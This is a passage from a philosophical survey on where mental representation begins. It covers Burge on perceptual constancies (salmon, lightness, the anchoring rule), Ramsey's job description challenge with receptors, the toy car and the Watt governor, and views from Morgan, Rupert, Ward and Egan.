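Burge thinks the simple cases have what he calls sensory registration instead of content. An animal's state registers something if the state correlates with or depends on that thing through the senses, and the correlation usually also has a biological function. *Origins of Perception* uses the broader term "information registration" for all such relations, including the sensitivity of a plant to light, a paramecium to chemicals and a water pump to the water level. Burge does not mind if biologists call all of this representation, but he thinks that using the word this way makes it harder to see the difference between perception and what a pump does.

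Liberals reply that a function adds the possibility of error, but Burge denies that this is the right kind of error. Performing a biological function is a practical success, a contribution to survival, while accuracy is not a practical matter, and he thinks either could occur entirely without the other. As he told Muñoz-Suárez in *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (2014), the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done". Adams and Maher put the point in everyday terms in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, saying that a fast but inaccurate sensory system is often good for an animal and a slow but accurate one is often bad for it. An animal might even benefit from false alarms about predators, if the extra running made it stronger.

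Millikan's theory already counts a beaver's needless tail slap as a mistake, even though slapping too often benefits beavers, so false alarms alone do not refute it. Burge therefore needs the further claim, which he makes in the book, that detecting a predator is not itself a biological function, and that only its contribution to the animal's response, and so to its fitness, is. This is harder to accept. Hearts have the function of pumping blood, not merely of helping their owners survive, and it is unclear why a detector couldn't likewise have the function of detecting. Burge's argument works against anyone who simply equates accuracy with usefulness, but the better liberal theories do not do that.

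### Salmon and newsprint

Salmon return from the ocean to breed where they hatched, partly by following chemical traces in the water. In the simplified account that Gross takes from Burge, the fish's head moves from side to side as it swims, sampling the water on each side. The fish then heads toward the stronger concentration, so if there are 6 units of the chemical on the left and 9 on the right, it goes right. Some state in the fish therefore correlates with the direction of the breeding ground, and it has the function of doing so.

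Burge denies that the state represents that direction, because the comparison of the two samples and its connection to the muscles already explain how the fish gets home. Adding that the state means "home is to the right" would not help us explain any more of the fish's turns. Gross points out that the fish even holds its course while conditions around it vary, so the mechanism preserves a constancy of some sort, but Burge does not count it as a perceptual constancy.

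His contrasting case is how a newspaper looks indoors and in sunlight. Suppose the paper reflects 80 percent of the light and the ink reflects 5 percent. In a room with 100 units of light, the eye receives 80 units from the paper and 5 from the ink. In sunlight a thousand times stronger, it receives 80,000 from the paper and 5,000 from the ink. The eye receives more than sixty times as much light from the black ink outdoors as from the white paper indoors, but the ink still looks black and the paper still looks white.

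This is hard for a visual system because the amount of light from a patch depends on both the surface and the illumination. White paper in shadow and grey paper in sunshine can send the same light to the eye. Psychologists call this an inverse problem because the system has to work back from an effect to its cause, though many causes could have produced it. Burge calls it the underdetermination problem. On his reading of vision science, the retina registers the light, and a series of lawlike transformations then leads to a state that attributes a particular lightness to the surface. He denies that the system represents the laws governing these transformations. The transformations favour causes that are common in the animal's environment, so they usually lead to an accurate state but produce illusions in unusual conditions.

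The anchoring theory of lightness, developed by psychologist Alan Gilchrist and his colleagues, shows how this might work. As Ganson, Bronner and Kerr describe it in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, the theory starts from relative amounts of light. The newspaper's white paper sends 16 times as much light as the ink, both indoors (80 ÷ 5) and outdoors (80,000 ÷ 5,000). But this ratio does not determine the two shades, because a grey that reflects 40 percent beside a black that reflects 2.5 percent would give the same ratio. The theory therefore adds an anchoring rule, on which the system treats whatever sends the most light as white. The rule gives the right answer for the newspaper, but in a scene whose lightest surface is a grey card, it wrongly makes the card look white.

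The ratios by themselves look no more like content than the salmon's comparison of left and right. The anchoring rule strengthens the case for content, because the theory now has to explain why people usually see the shade of a surface correctly and why they see the grey card incorrectly. Those facts are hard even to state without mentioning accuracy. Burge argues the same about vision science in general, which he regards as more rigorous than much of biology. He says its basic explanations are about how accurate and inaccurate perceptions arise. Egan denies that such explanations ever need content, and disagrees with Burge about both this case and the salmon.

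### Perceptual constancies

Lightness constancy is one of several perceptual constancies, which are capacities to represent a feature or thing as the same even when the stimulation it causes varies greatly. People see a square as square both from the front and at an angle, although its image on the retina changes shape. Music from a loudspeaker sounds equally loud to people as they walk toward it. Bats and dolphins can use sonar to locate objects that return very different echoes.

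Burge holds that having such constancies is sufficient, and probably necessary, for a sensory system to be perceptual, and that perception is the most basic kind of representation. Constancies matter to him because they separate the effects of the animal's own situation, such as its angle of view, from what is in the environment. He calls this objectification. It does not take much intelligence, and Burge credits bees and spiders with constancies. He also allows that an animal could perceive lightness or colour but nothing about space. An animal also does not need a separate constancy for everything it perceives. Gross explains that, on Burge's view, an animal can come to represent time because its sensitivity to the order of events is tied to its perception of other things.

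Constancies also help determine what a state represents. Burge told Muñoz-Suárez that an animal must be able to discriminate whatever it perceives, and must do so through a capacity with constancies. What the animal eats, avoids and mates with rules out strange candidates, such as patterns of light on its own retina, but little else. Gross reports that Burge does not think such facts can determine whether a frog sees a fly as a fly or as a small black moving thing.

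On Burge's view, content begins partway through perceptual processing. In *Reply to Block* (2014), he calls the first inputs to a perceptual system, and the very early results of processing them, "pre-representational". These would presumably include Artiga's dark-spot detectors in the thalamus. But later states can have content even before the final percept. Burge thinks that we can see something as a face only because the visual system first attributes certain shapes to it, and that this attribution is itself a perceptual state with content.

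### A criterion that presupposes what it tests for

Gross argues that we cannot find out whether an animal represents anything by looking for constancies in it. The salmon's mechanism, like lightness constancy, keeps something steady while the surroundings change. Lightness constancy is perceptual, and the salmon's constancy is not, because only the first works by operations on representations. We would therefore need to know whether there are representations before we could tell whether the constancy is of the right kind.

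In *Origins of Perception*, Burge acknowledges that defining perception by perceptual constancies would be circular, and that it is trivial to say they are sufficient for perception. Only the claim that they are necessary is a substantive conjecture, which he bases mainly on how scientists explain the senses of actual animals. Because of this circularity, constancy cannot settle a dispute about whether an animal perceives something. Fruit flies, for example, have a circuit that helps them recognise an odour at different concentrations. Someone who is unsure whether the fly represents the odour will be equally unsure whether this is a perceptual constancy or only the salmon's kind.

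Burge replies that we don't need to define representation in other terms. According to *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), he holds that we can neither reduce representations to information or biological function nor replace them with these. Burge told Muñoz-Suárez that a scientific notion is justified by its role in successful explanations. Philosophers who tried to "naturalize" content assumed that the vocabulary of psychology was suspect until someone translated it into the vocabulary of physics, chemistry or biology. Burge sees no reason to believe this. He considers psychology naturalistic enough if it invokes no miracles and follows rigorous methods. He does not rule out a future reduction, but he thinks the ones philosophers have offered are far too unspecific to replace the explanations that vision scientists give.

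This is a fair answer to the charge that content is unscientific, but a weaker answer to the question of where content begins. As Artiga pointed out, scientists also speak of representation in retinas and in insects, including bees, and Burge dismisses much of that as loose usage. He therefore has to judge which of their explanations would be worse without the word, rather than just count how often they use it. In the disputed cases, people disagree about that judgment.

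### Does anything in vision science mark the line?

Even without a definition, the term "constancy" might pick out a real kind, just as people could pick out gold before they knew about atomic numbers. Ganson and colleagues accept Burge's method of looking to psychology, but they argue that the psychology does not support him. They mainly dispute the link he draws between constancies and the inverse problem. If the link holds, constancies should occur where a system must rely on a constraint, an assumption such as "the brightest surface is white", to go beyond its input.

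Ganson and colleagues give a case of each without the other. Seeing how far away things are usually requires constraints, since the retinal image is flat. Burge therefore speaks of "distance constancy", meaning that a red circle and a blue square can both look one metre away. Ganson and colleagues reply that this is not a constancy recognised by psychologists, who speak of lightness constancy because vision has to distinguish a change in the surface from a change in the light. Seeing distance involves no comparable problem. If any stability counted, tasting the juniper in a slightly diluted gin would also be a constancy, and taste is one of the senses that Burge mostly excludes.

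Fruit flies are the opposite case. A fly turns to follow movement in the scene around it, but its own turning makes the scene appear to move the other way, so it needs to tell the two kinds of movement apart. If the scene appears to shift 10 degrees to the right just as the fly turns 10 degrees to the left, the scene itself has not moved. Assuming that the fly's visual system receives a copy of the command to turn, it can calculate this by subtracting the shift due to the turn from the total shift. This is a constancy in the perception of direction, but it involves no guesswork. Burge seems to respond that some constancies of direction are not genuine, a reply that Ganson and colleagues consider ad hoc.

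They also use one of Burge's own examples of perception against him. When both eyes fixate a nearby point, they turn inward, and the angle θ between their lines of sight gives the distance. For eyes 6 centimetres apart and a point straight ahead, the distance is 3 cm ÷ tan(θ/2). An angle of about 6.9 degrees puts the point 50 centimetres away, and 3.4 degrees puts it a metre away. This is geometry applied to a signal about the position of the eyes. Burge objects that the geometry does not guarantee that there is anything to see at that point. This is true, but the angle still fixes the distance to the point. The example seems to be a bigger problem for his account than the fly, because he can deny that the fly perceives but already counts this case as perception.

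Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, lists Olin among the critics of Burge's account of constancies. Olin argues that Burge has not secured the difference between perception and "mere" sensation, partly because some constancies may need less processing than Burge supposes. In principle, the ratios between the responses of the eye's colour receptors could support some colour constancy, because those ratios stay nearly the same when the illumination changes. The system might then respond to a quantity that is already steady in the stimulation, much as the salmon responds to a difference. As with the newspaper, the ratios give only the relations between surfaces, so using them would not remove every inverse problem. But it does suggest that some constancies fall on the sensation side of Burge's distinction.

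Springle questions whether constancies show that perception has the function of being accurate. In many experiments, people's answers about size and shape depended on the instructions. When asked how big a distant object really was, people answered correctly or overestimated. When asked how big it looked, they often gave a size smaller than the real one. In 1902 Franz Hillebrand had people arrange cords on a table so that the cords looked parallel, and people made them spread apart with distance. Springle concludes that the constancies are poor evidence of a system for getting the objective world right, and suggests that perceptual states might instead be appropriate or inappropriate for guiding action. But a percept that makes distant things look too small still seems to misrepresent their size. The experiments count more against the claim that vision has the function of being perfectly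 accurate than against the claim that it has accuracy conditions.

Ganson and colleagues' last objection builds on Dretske's point that a learned response depends on what the animal's inner state has indicated. But an animal with excellent shape constancy may use it only to trigger an instinctive response, which it would keep making even if the shape came to indicate something else. In that case, they argue, the content of the state does not help explain the response. Burge's answer to Dretske is that the relevant kinds of learning already presuppose perception. He can also say that vision scientists want to explain how animals perceive shapes, whatever the animals then do.

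That second reply may concede too much. If we ask how an animal perceives a shape correctly, the answer will mention correctness. But a liberal can likewise ask how a salmon correctly finds the direction of its home stream. Whether content is needed therefore depends partly on how we describe what needs explaining, and the test gives no way to choose that description.

### Constancy as an addition to a liberal theory

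Schulte's less liberal theory borrows constancy from Burge and keeps the appeal to functions. According to Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Schulte extends Neander's theory to explain why visual experiences represent the colours and shapes of objects and not the incoming light. The idea is that if a state stays the same when the light changes but the surface does not, it is tracking the surface. Requiring constancy would also answer Burge's complaint that functions are found everywhere, since few bacteria have anything like lightness constancy. Balthazar objects that, in the case of colour, surfaces and light interact in complicated ways to stimulate the eye.

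Gross's more basic objection is that Schulte's account would be circular if Burge is right. Schulte wants to explain representation in terms of functions and constancies, but on Burge's view, we can distinguish perceptual constancies from the salmon's kind only by saying that the perceptual ones involve representations. This circularity is a problem for Schulte but not for Burge, because only Schulte is offering a reduction.

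Schulte could define constancy without mentioning content, as a capacity to enter the same state in response to the same distant feature through different stimulations. Salmon might meet this definition. Schulte could then accept that salmon represent, which a moderate liberal might not mind, or look for a further difference between their systems and perceptual ones. Burge hints at one when he remarks that perceptual systems have processing specific to particular features of the environment, while systems like the salmon's rely on general techniques such as weighting and averaging. He doesn't try to turn this remark into a definition, but nothing in it obviously depends on content. If someone did develop it into a definition, it would give Schulte the condition he is looking for. It would also give Burge a criterion, though he says he doesn't need one.

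### Smell, temperature and the way home

Burge finds few constancies in smell and taste and concludes that they are largely not perceptual. Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, asks how a smell could systematically affect our beliefs if it had no content, and whether our sense of temperature doesn't sometimes misrepresent how warm a thing is. He complains that Burge stipulates that content requires constancy without considering what explanations might use the content of a smell. He adds that Bayesian models of perception, which have been very successful, use a notion of content that does not depend on constancies.

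Burge's position is a little more flexible than this suggests, because he prefers to classify particular capacities instead of whole senses. The salty taste of food may involve no perception, but locating the taste on the tongue does, because it draws on the body's sense of its own layout. If researchers found perceptual constancies in smell, he would accept that smell is partly perceptual. His view of temperature also has some independent support. Springle describes Kathleen Akins's argument that the nerves for warmth and cold signal how the body is being affected and do not measure temperature accurately. A metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature because it draws heat out of the hand faster. We can say that the feeling is about right for the hand and only the belief that the metal is colder is false.

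Navigation is a harder case. Burge holds that bees do not rely on perception when they fly fast along a route, although biologists ascribe content to the states that guide them. He says something similar about many animals that find their way home by path integration, that is, by keeping a running total of their own movements. An ant can keep this total from the effort of its steps and the strain on its joints when it turns. If it walks 30 steps east and 40 steps north, the total corresponds to a point 50 steps from its start in a straight line, and the ant can walk straight back. Burge argues that registering effort and strain involves no perceptual constancies, and that adding up these registrations cannot make them about space.

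But suppose someone picks up the ant before it sets off and puts it down 10 steps further east. Guided by the same total, it will walk 50 steps and end up 10 steps east of the nest. This looks much like Shea's example of the person in prism goggles, where an inaccurate state explains the size and direction of the miss. Burge can reply that the total and the displacement explain where the ant ends up, and that calling the total inaccurate adds nothing. But we could say the same about the grey card, since the anchoring rule and the light explain the response whether or not we call it an illusion. The ant's total even stays the same through changes in stimulation, since it would not have differed if the ant had gone north first or wandered around before reaching the same spot. Burge denies that this is a perceptual constancy, but because he does not define perceptual constancy in other terms,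 it is hard to check whether he is right.

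## The demand that an inner state do the work of a representation

Burge asks whether an explanation needs content. William Ramsey asks what a state inside a physical system would have to do to count as a representation at all. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he argues that it is not enough for the state to respond to one thing and trigger another, and that many of the inner states psychologists and neuroscientists call representations do no more than this.

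These scientific theories could still be true. In the book's first chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey compares them with early Copernican astronomy. Ptolemy needed a solid sphere to hold the stars in formation as they circled the Earth. Copernicus proposed that the Earth turns instead, so the stars no longer needed a sphere to hold them, but he and others kept the spheres. Ramsey thinks talk of representation has similarly outlived its purpose.

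### The job description challenge

Ramsey thinks that anyone who says an inner state is a representation must explain, in physical or computational terms, how it works as one in that system. He calls this the job description challenge. A biologist who says that a structure in the body is a pump should likewise be able to explain how it pumps. If she answers that it absorbs a chemical and does nothing else, she has described something more like a sponge.

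To do the work of a representation, an inner state must have content that is relevant to what the state does. Rupert (2018) illustrates this in *Representation and mental representation* with an opera singer whose voice shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but that meaning may have nothing to do with why the glass breaks. Similarly, an inner state could have content that makes no difference to how the system uses the state.

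The challenge also differs from the question of what gives a state its content. A compass needle is about magnetic north because its position depends on magnetic north. But it works as a representation because people look at it to find out which way they are facing, and someone could understand the dependence without knowing about this use. Nobody inside the brain looks at its states, so Ramsey wants a description of how they are used that requires no reader but that we would still recognise as using a representation.

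Ramsey thinks the best-known liberal theories fail in opposite ways. Millikan relies on a consumer that treats a state as indicating something, but does not explain clearly enough what treating a state that way would amount to in a brain. Dretske explains everything in mechanical terms, but so many things meet his conditions that the conditions no longer seem to have much to do with representation. Ramsey also offers a counterexample to an even looser definition by Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, which says that X designates Y for a process if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. When Ramsey drinks a beer, his digestion takes it as input and then behaves in a way that depends on what he has already eaten, so by Newell's definition the beer designates his earlier meal.

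Ramsey compares each proposed representation with our ordinary understanding of what representations do. A scientist might object that "representation" is a technical term and need not match the everyday one. In response, Ramsey asks us to imagine a "representational theory of disease" in which the representations turn out to be viruses and bacteria. The germs would explain a great deal, but calling them representations would add nothing to the explanation. He admits that his comparison requires judgment, since he doubts that maps, words, beliefs and pictures share any defining feature, so his verdicts are only as reliable as our intuitions about odd cases.

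### Receptors and the firing pin

In this debate, a receptor is a state that reliably responds to some condition and triggers a further effect. Neuroscientists often say that a cell represents an edge or a fly because edges or flies reliably make it fire. Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, reports Ramsey's main objection to this practice, that the same reasoning would make the firing pin of a gun a representation. The pin reliably moves forward when someone pulls the trigger, so its movement would represent that the trigger has been pulled. Hardly anyone believes this, and we can explain how guns work without assuming that the pin represents anything.

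Adding the requirement of a function does not obviously help, since gunmakers include the firing pin because it moves when the trigger does. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, describes another of Ramsey's examples, in which someone plants a tree for shade. The tree's shadow depends on the position of the sun, and the owner uses that dependence only to keep cool. The shadow would be a representation if the owner used it as a sundial. So a system can use a reliable dependence without using it as a source of information.

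A liberal could try to exclude the pin with one of Artiga's tests, but the test would not exclude the automatic taps that Morgan also discusses. The test requires that some other signal could have done the same job. The pin has to strike the cartridge, so it contributes force and is not an arbitrary signal. A tap's infrared sensor turns on the water when it detects a hand, and many other signals could do this equally well. Ramsey would say that the sensor does for the automatic tap what the handle does for an ordinary one. The tap seems a better example for him than the gun.

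Morgan thinks the argument proves less than Ramsey wants. Fruit flies have temperature-sensitive neurons that help them avoid extreme heat. The fly uses these neurons to stay cool, as the owner uses the tree, but it could also be learning from them where the heat is. Similarly, someone who reads a weather forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella also learns how likely it is to rain. Ramsey's examples show that a state is not a representation merely because it is a receptor, but they leave open whether some receptors are representations for a further reason.

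### A car that steers by a groove

Ramsey thinks some inner states do pass his test, because they work like maps. He describes two driverless toy cars that go around an S-shaped curve. One has a rod that, when pushed inward, turns the steering wheel the opposite way. The other has an internal S-shaped groove. As the car moves forward, a small rudder travels along the groove and turns the front wheels.

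The rod is a receptor, but Ramsey regards the groove as a representation of the road. Suppose the groove is a hundredth of the road's length, so that a bend 3 centimetres along the groove matches a bend 3 metres along the road. If the maker cuts the bend at 4 centimetres by mistake, the car turns a metre late. The groove's shape explains how the car moves, and its match with the road's shape explains why the car stays on the road. Nobody has to look at the groove for this to happen, so it has the kind of use without a reader that Ramsey was asking for.

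Philosophers call such states structural representations. Ramsey finds them mainly in classical computational theories, which explain thinking as the manipulation of symbols, and in many of these theories the symbols belong to an inner model of what the person is thinking about. He finds mostly receptors in newer theories based on neuroscience and networks of simple units. Morgan disputes this division because, in some trained networks, the distances between patterns of activity mirror similarities between the things the network has learned to classify.

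Ramsey also accepts a second kind of representation. Suppose a calculator multiplies 6 by 4 through repeated addition, passing through the totals 6, 12, 18 and 24. To explain how it multiplies, we say that one of its parts adds, and a part that adds must take in and put out states that stand for numbers. So the intermediate totals would be representations, as well as the answer on the display. Morgan replies that breaking a task into simpler steps is supposed to explain it through steps that do not deal with the same subject matter. This seems too strict for the calculator, whose steps are clearly simpler than multiplication even though they involve numbers. But Egan's point about adding, that several assignments of numbers can fit the same causal pattern, is still a problem for anyone who holds that the calculator's inner workings alone determine what its states stand for.

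### Structural correspondence is cheap

Mathematicians have a precise notion of matching structure. Take a set A with a relation R among its members, and a set B with a relation S. A function f from A to B preserves the structure if, for all x and y in A,

x R y ⇒ f(x) S f(y)

In words, whenever R holds between two members of A, S holds between the corresponding members of B. Such a function is called a homomorphism. It is an isomorphism if it also pairs the members of A and B one to one with none left over, and R holds between two members of A exactly when S holds between their counterparts in B. On a subway map, for example, A could be the dots, B the stations, R "joined by a line" and S "next to each other on a route".

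Correspondences of this kind are easy to find. Ben Nevis, Mont Blanc and Everest can be ordered by height, and a spoon, a shoe and a brick by weight. If we pair the lowest mountain with the lightest object and so on, "higher than" matches "heavier than", so the two sets are isomorphic. The same is true of any equal numbers of mountains and objects, as long as no two mountains have the same height and no two objects have the same weight. Yet the brick does not represent Everest. Morgan observes that the New York subway map might match the connections among some neurons in your brain, but the map does not represent those neurons. Everything also has the same structure as itself, but few things represent themselves.

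Something therefore has to determine which correspondence counts. Ramsey sometimes suggests that this depends on what scientists are trying to explain. If they want to know how a rat finds its way home, the map in its brain represents its surroundings and not some constellation with the same arrangement. Morgan objects that, on this view, rats' maps had no definite content until somebody studied rats.

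C. Randy Gallistel, a psychologist who studies learning and navigation in animals, offers a better solution. As Morgan explains it, Gallistel sets three conditions for an inner system to represent an outer one. The two must be homomorphic, changes in the outer system must causally influence the inner one and so maintain the homomorphism, and the inner system must guide the animal's behaviour toward the outer one. The spoon, shoe and brick meet only the first condition.

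### Do receptors have structure too?

Morgan then argues that any receptor that guides behaviour also meets Gallistel's conditions. The fruit fly's neurons respond in proportion to the temperature, so their activity levels have the same order as the temperatures. Even a state with only two values has some structure. A car's oil light shows only whether the oil is low, while its fuel gauge shows many levels of fuel, but both are measuring instruments. Gallistel's other two conditions are almost the same as Dretske's, because both writers require a causal dependence that the animal exploits to act successfully. If so, receptors and structural representations are the same thing, and Ramsey cannot reject one while accepting the other.

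Circadian clocks are chemical processes in nearly all living things that repeat about every 24 hours, and daylight keeps them in step with the Earth's rotation. Gallistel and Dretske both count them as representations. The Somalian cavefish has evolved in darkness for millions of years, and its clock has drifted to a period of 47 hours. The clock still helps regulate the fish's metabolism, but nothing outside the fish keeps it in step, so Morgan says that it represents nothing on either theory. Plants have working clocks too, which suggests that structural representation is not a mark of having a mind.

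The argument works well against Gallistel's version of structural representation, but Ramsey's toy car does not fit that version because its groove does not respond to the road. If someone straightened the road, the groove would keep its bends and steer the car off the edge. The person who cut the groove may have been responding to the road, but the car itself detects nothing. So if we count the groove as a structural representation, not all structural representations are receptors.

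That does not save Ramsey's case against receptors, since the fly's neurons may still have enough structure to count as representations. He could reply that the structure itself has to explain something. The order and spacing of the groove's bends explain a series of turns, while the oil light's only "structure" is that it can be on or off, which explains nothing beyond the fact that it responds to the oil. This distinction is reasonable, but it comes in degrees. Morgan accepts that some correspondences are much richer than others, but thinks this affects only how much a state can represent, not whether it represents.

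### The Watt governor

The most disputed mechanical example is the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines running at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and upward, which partly closes a valve and reduces the supply of steam. When the engine slows down, the arms fall and the valve opens. The dispute is over whether the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed.

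Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the angle of the arms on a steam engine's governor does not represent the engine's speed. He was defending the idea that cognition may be more like the governor, in which several quantities continuously influence one another, than like computing. His general test, like Burge's, is whether talk of representation adds anything to the explanation. Ward (2026) quotes it in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*. Van Gelder thought that equations describing how the arms and the engine affect each other would explain the governor completely.

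He also pointed out that the angle matches the speed only when the engine is running steadily. For arms of length L on a spindle turning at a constant rate ω, and with g for gravity, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical, where

cos θ = g / (L ω²)

With arms 30 centimetres long, the arms settle at an angle of about 45 degrees at 65 revolutions a minute and about 60 degrees at 77. If the speed suddenly rises from 65 to 77, the arms are still at 45 degrees for a moment because the heavy balls take time to move. The speed determines how the arms accelerate, not where they are, and the arms in turn change the speed through the valve. Van Gelder thought that "stands for" was too simple a description of two quantities that continuously affect each other.

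William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed. The valve cannot respond directly to the engine's speed, so the arms convert the speed into a position, which the linkage uses to set the valve. This is why an engineer would put arms there. The angle stands in for the speed, and the valve mechanism is its consumer. The equations describe how the whole system changes over time, but we also want to know what each part contributes.

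The delay in the arms need not count against Bechtel. Representations can be wrong, and one could say that the valve stays open too far because the arms briefly represent the speed as lower than it is. But the equations also explain why the valve stays open too far, and they predict how long this will last. Bechtel's description seems more useful for understanding why the governor has arms, and van Gelder's for predicting what the engine will do over the next few seconds. By Ramsey's standard the arms look like a receptor, since they respond to the speed and move the valve. Morgan's argument also applies, because at steady speeds the order of the angles mirrors the order of the speeds.

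### Can covariation ever amount to content?

Dan Hutto and Erik Myin go further than Ramsey and hold that covariation never amounts to content, however a system uses it. The rings of a tree vary with its age, but they are not true or false claims about it. Evolution can make an animal respond to such regularities in ways that serve it well or badly, but Hutto and Myin think this produces only responses, not content. They call the difficulty of explaining how covariation could produce content the hard problem of content. They conclude that basic cognition, the kind that animals and people have independently of language, has no content.

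Rupert replies that scientists are allowed to define their terms. Hutto and Myin object to Dretske that bits of the world do not indicate other bits, but Dretske defined "indication" mathematically, in terms of probabilities. According to Rupert, the relation Dretske defined should be judged by whether it helps explain intelligent behaviour, not by whether it has the features we associate with the word before doing any science.

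The reply succeeds against the complaint about indication, but Ramsey's theory of disease shows how it could fail. A theorist is free to define "representation" so that it covers viruses, and citing them would explain a lot about disease. Rupert admits that stipulation has limits and that they are hard to specify.

His own account avoids the problem by describing only mental representations, and he leaves open whether a detector outside a mind represents anything. On his view, a detector becomes a mental representation when it meets three conditions. It must belong to a system whose parts interact to produce intelligent behaviour. It must help guide that behaviour partly because of what it responds to, as a representation of cows might affect how an animal acts toward cows. Finally, it must have acquired this role through distinctively cognitive processing. One of his examples of such processing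 is backpropagation, which trains artificial networks by using errors in the output to determine how their internal connections should change.

The firing pin and the governor fail the first condition, while many neurons would meet all three. Hutto and Myin could still ask why a state that has no content on its own should gain it by becoming part of a more sophisticated system. Rupert can answer that the system now uses the state to deal with a particular thing in the world, and that cognitive science needs nothing more from content. That answer will satisfy people who want to know what psychologists are talking about, but it is less likely to satisfy someone who thinks that only claims can be true or false and that neurons don't make claims.

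### Parts of organisms, and what the challenge asks

Akagi also appeals to the surrounding system, but to explain how scientists use the word "representation". According to *Representation Re-construed*, scientists call a receptor a representation only if it is part of something they see as an organism. This involves attributing goals and behaviour to it, and believing that it contains mechanisms that produce this behaviour and so promote the goals. The receptor must also belong to one of these mechanisms.

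We easily see frogs in this way, but not guns, so scientists ascribe representations to the frog's visual system and not to the firing pin. The goals also help determine the content, which for the frog would be flies and not pellets. The proposal predicts that we will hesitate about cases in between, such as Herbert, a robot that wandered around an MIT laboratory collecting soda cans. People who would say that Herbert wanted the cans will probably also say that it represented them.

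This is a plausible account of why so few scientists ascribe beliefs to firearms. But it explains when people ascribe representations, not whether they are right to. *Representation Re-construed* acknowledges this and allows that a further theory might justify the practice or show that it is mistaken. The proposal also seems to count as representations some cases that Ramsey rejects. For example, he criticises Millikan for treating a rush of adrenalin as something like a representation of danger, but adrenalin is part of how an animal produces behaviour that helps it survive.

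The challenge may be ambiguous. In *What Is the Job of the Job Description Challenge?*, Klein and Clutton distinguish esoteric semantics, which concerns how a representation relates to the world, from exoteric semantics, which concerns what representations mean within a computational framework. In the calculator, we could ask what the carry switch contributes to the addition without asking whether the user is adding euros or apples. Klein and Clutton find three ways to use cognitive science to answer Ramsey, and argue that two of them make the challenge easy to meet but uninteresting. They think recent writers have concentrated on those two.

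Klein and Clutton prefer to read the challenge as a question about how the two kinds of semantics interact. That question has no general answer, so we have to look at one case at a time, and they think that some cases meet the challenge. If they are right, Ramsey was too ambitious in trying to judge whole families of theories at once.

### States that direct action

These examples are all states that might represent how things are. Other states, such as a command from the brain to the hand, affect what a system does. Ward calls these directive states and asks what would make one a representation. Some are clearly just causes. The heart's contractions distribute oxygen around the body, but we wouldn't say that the heart tells the blood to distribute oxygen. A nerve cell running from the spinal cord to a muscle makes the muscle contract, but Ward denies that its firing represents the command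 "contract". Ward calls states like these triggers, and they are the counterpart of receptors among directive states.

Ward proposes that a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, might meet this condition. It can lead the monkey to grasp an object with various combinations of fingers, depending on the object's shape and where the hand starts. The state then helps explain why the monkey manages to grasp things in varied conditions. Similarly, a person's intention to get the last ingredient for dinner could lead them to the supermarket, a neighbour's door or the garden.

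The state's contribution must also be specific, meaning roughly that small changes in the state would make small changes in the outcome. We could hardly throw a ball without the parts of the cerebellum that keep us balanced, but they do not represent "throw the ball", because they contribute to many other actions in the same way. Ward also applies the proposal to the governor. The angle of its arms does not represent a command to the valve, because it can set the valve in only one way, through a fixed linkage.

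This resembles Burge's constancies. In both perception and action, something stays constant while other things vary, and Ward thinks this is why it is useful to talk about representation.

One difficulty is how to count behaviours. A heart can pump blood at 80 beats a minute or at 90, and if those are different behaviours, then the heart commands the blood after all. Ward considers counting behaviours according to the purpose of the explanation, but then the same state would be a representation in one explanation and not in another. The alternative is to count two behaviours as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently, but this criterion would need to be worked out further.

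Thermostats raise another problem for Ward's conditions. Suppose a dial is set to 20 degrees and can turn on either a heater or an air conditioner. If we turn it to 21, the room ends up one degree warmer. The dial's setting brings about a specific outcome by different means, so it seems to meet both conditions. A liberal about representation might welcome this result, and the dial has a meaning for its users anyway. But the conditions don't mention users, so a self-setting thermostat would qualify too.

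The proposal is stricter than neuroscientists' usage, and Ward accepts that many states they call motor commands would not count as representations. The proposal also appears to conflict with theories of signalling on which a signal is more like a command the more closely it is tied to one response. Ward replies that those theories assume the signal represents something and address only whether it describes or commands.

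### Use when the object is absent

The rod on the toy car needs something to push it, and an oil light needs a sensor in contact with the oil, but people can think about things that are nowhere near them. Morgan quotes Andy Clark's example of someone on holiday in Rome who counts the windows of an apartment in New York. It is hard to see how anyone could do this without some inner stand-in for the apartment. Many philosophers therefore hold that a state represents a thing only if it can occur when the thing is absent. Orlandi uses such a requirement in an argument about vision.

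Philosophers understand the requirement in different ways. If it means only that the state can sometimes occur without its object, it is very weak. Even the frog's fibres fire at a pellet when there is no fly, and a faulty oil light comes on when there is plenty of oil. Ward notes that the requirement is attractive partly because it makes room for misrepresentation, but merely being able to misfire seems enough for that.

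A stronger version requires that the system can use the state without any current input from the object. The psychologist Kenneth Craik described the advantages in 1943. An animal with a small-scale model of the world in its head could try out several actions in the model and choose the best one before acting. The toy car cannot do this, because the rudder moves along the groove only when the car moves along the road. If the car could disconnect the rudder from its wheels, run it along the whole groove while parked, and slow down in advance for any sharp bend it found, it would be much harder to deny that the car was using the groove as a map.

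Circadian clocks fall between the two versions. A plant's clock runs by itself and daylight only corrects it, so it can keep time through a dark day and prepare the plant for dawn before it comes. But the plant presumably cannot run the clock ahead to find out what would happen if it opened its leaves earlier. Morgan concludes that structural representations may be genuine representations without being mental ones, and that explaining memory and imagination will require a richer notion of representation than either Ramsey's or Dretske's.

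The stronger version may be a good test for the kind of representation involved in planning, but it is too strict for representation in general. When someone sees a bump on a page, the percept depends on the light now reaching the eye, and the person usually cannot produce the same percept at will. The percept can still be wrong about the page. If the stronger version applied to all representation, seeing the bump would have no content, but imagining it later would.

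## The deflationary view and the explanatory value of content

Burge, Ramsey and the liberals disagree about which inner states have content, but they all treat this as a question about the states themselves. Frances Egan thinks it is partly a question about the theorists who describe those states. In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), she argues that vehicles such as firing patterns are as real as anything else in science, but that their content is a description theorists add for their own purposes. The same kind of state could therefore have had another content, or none, as she explains in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*.

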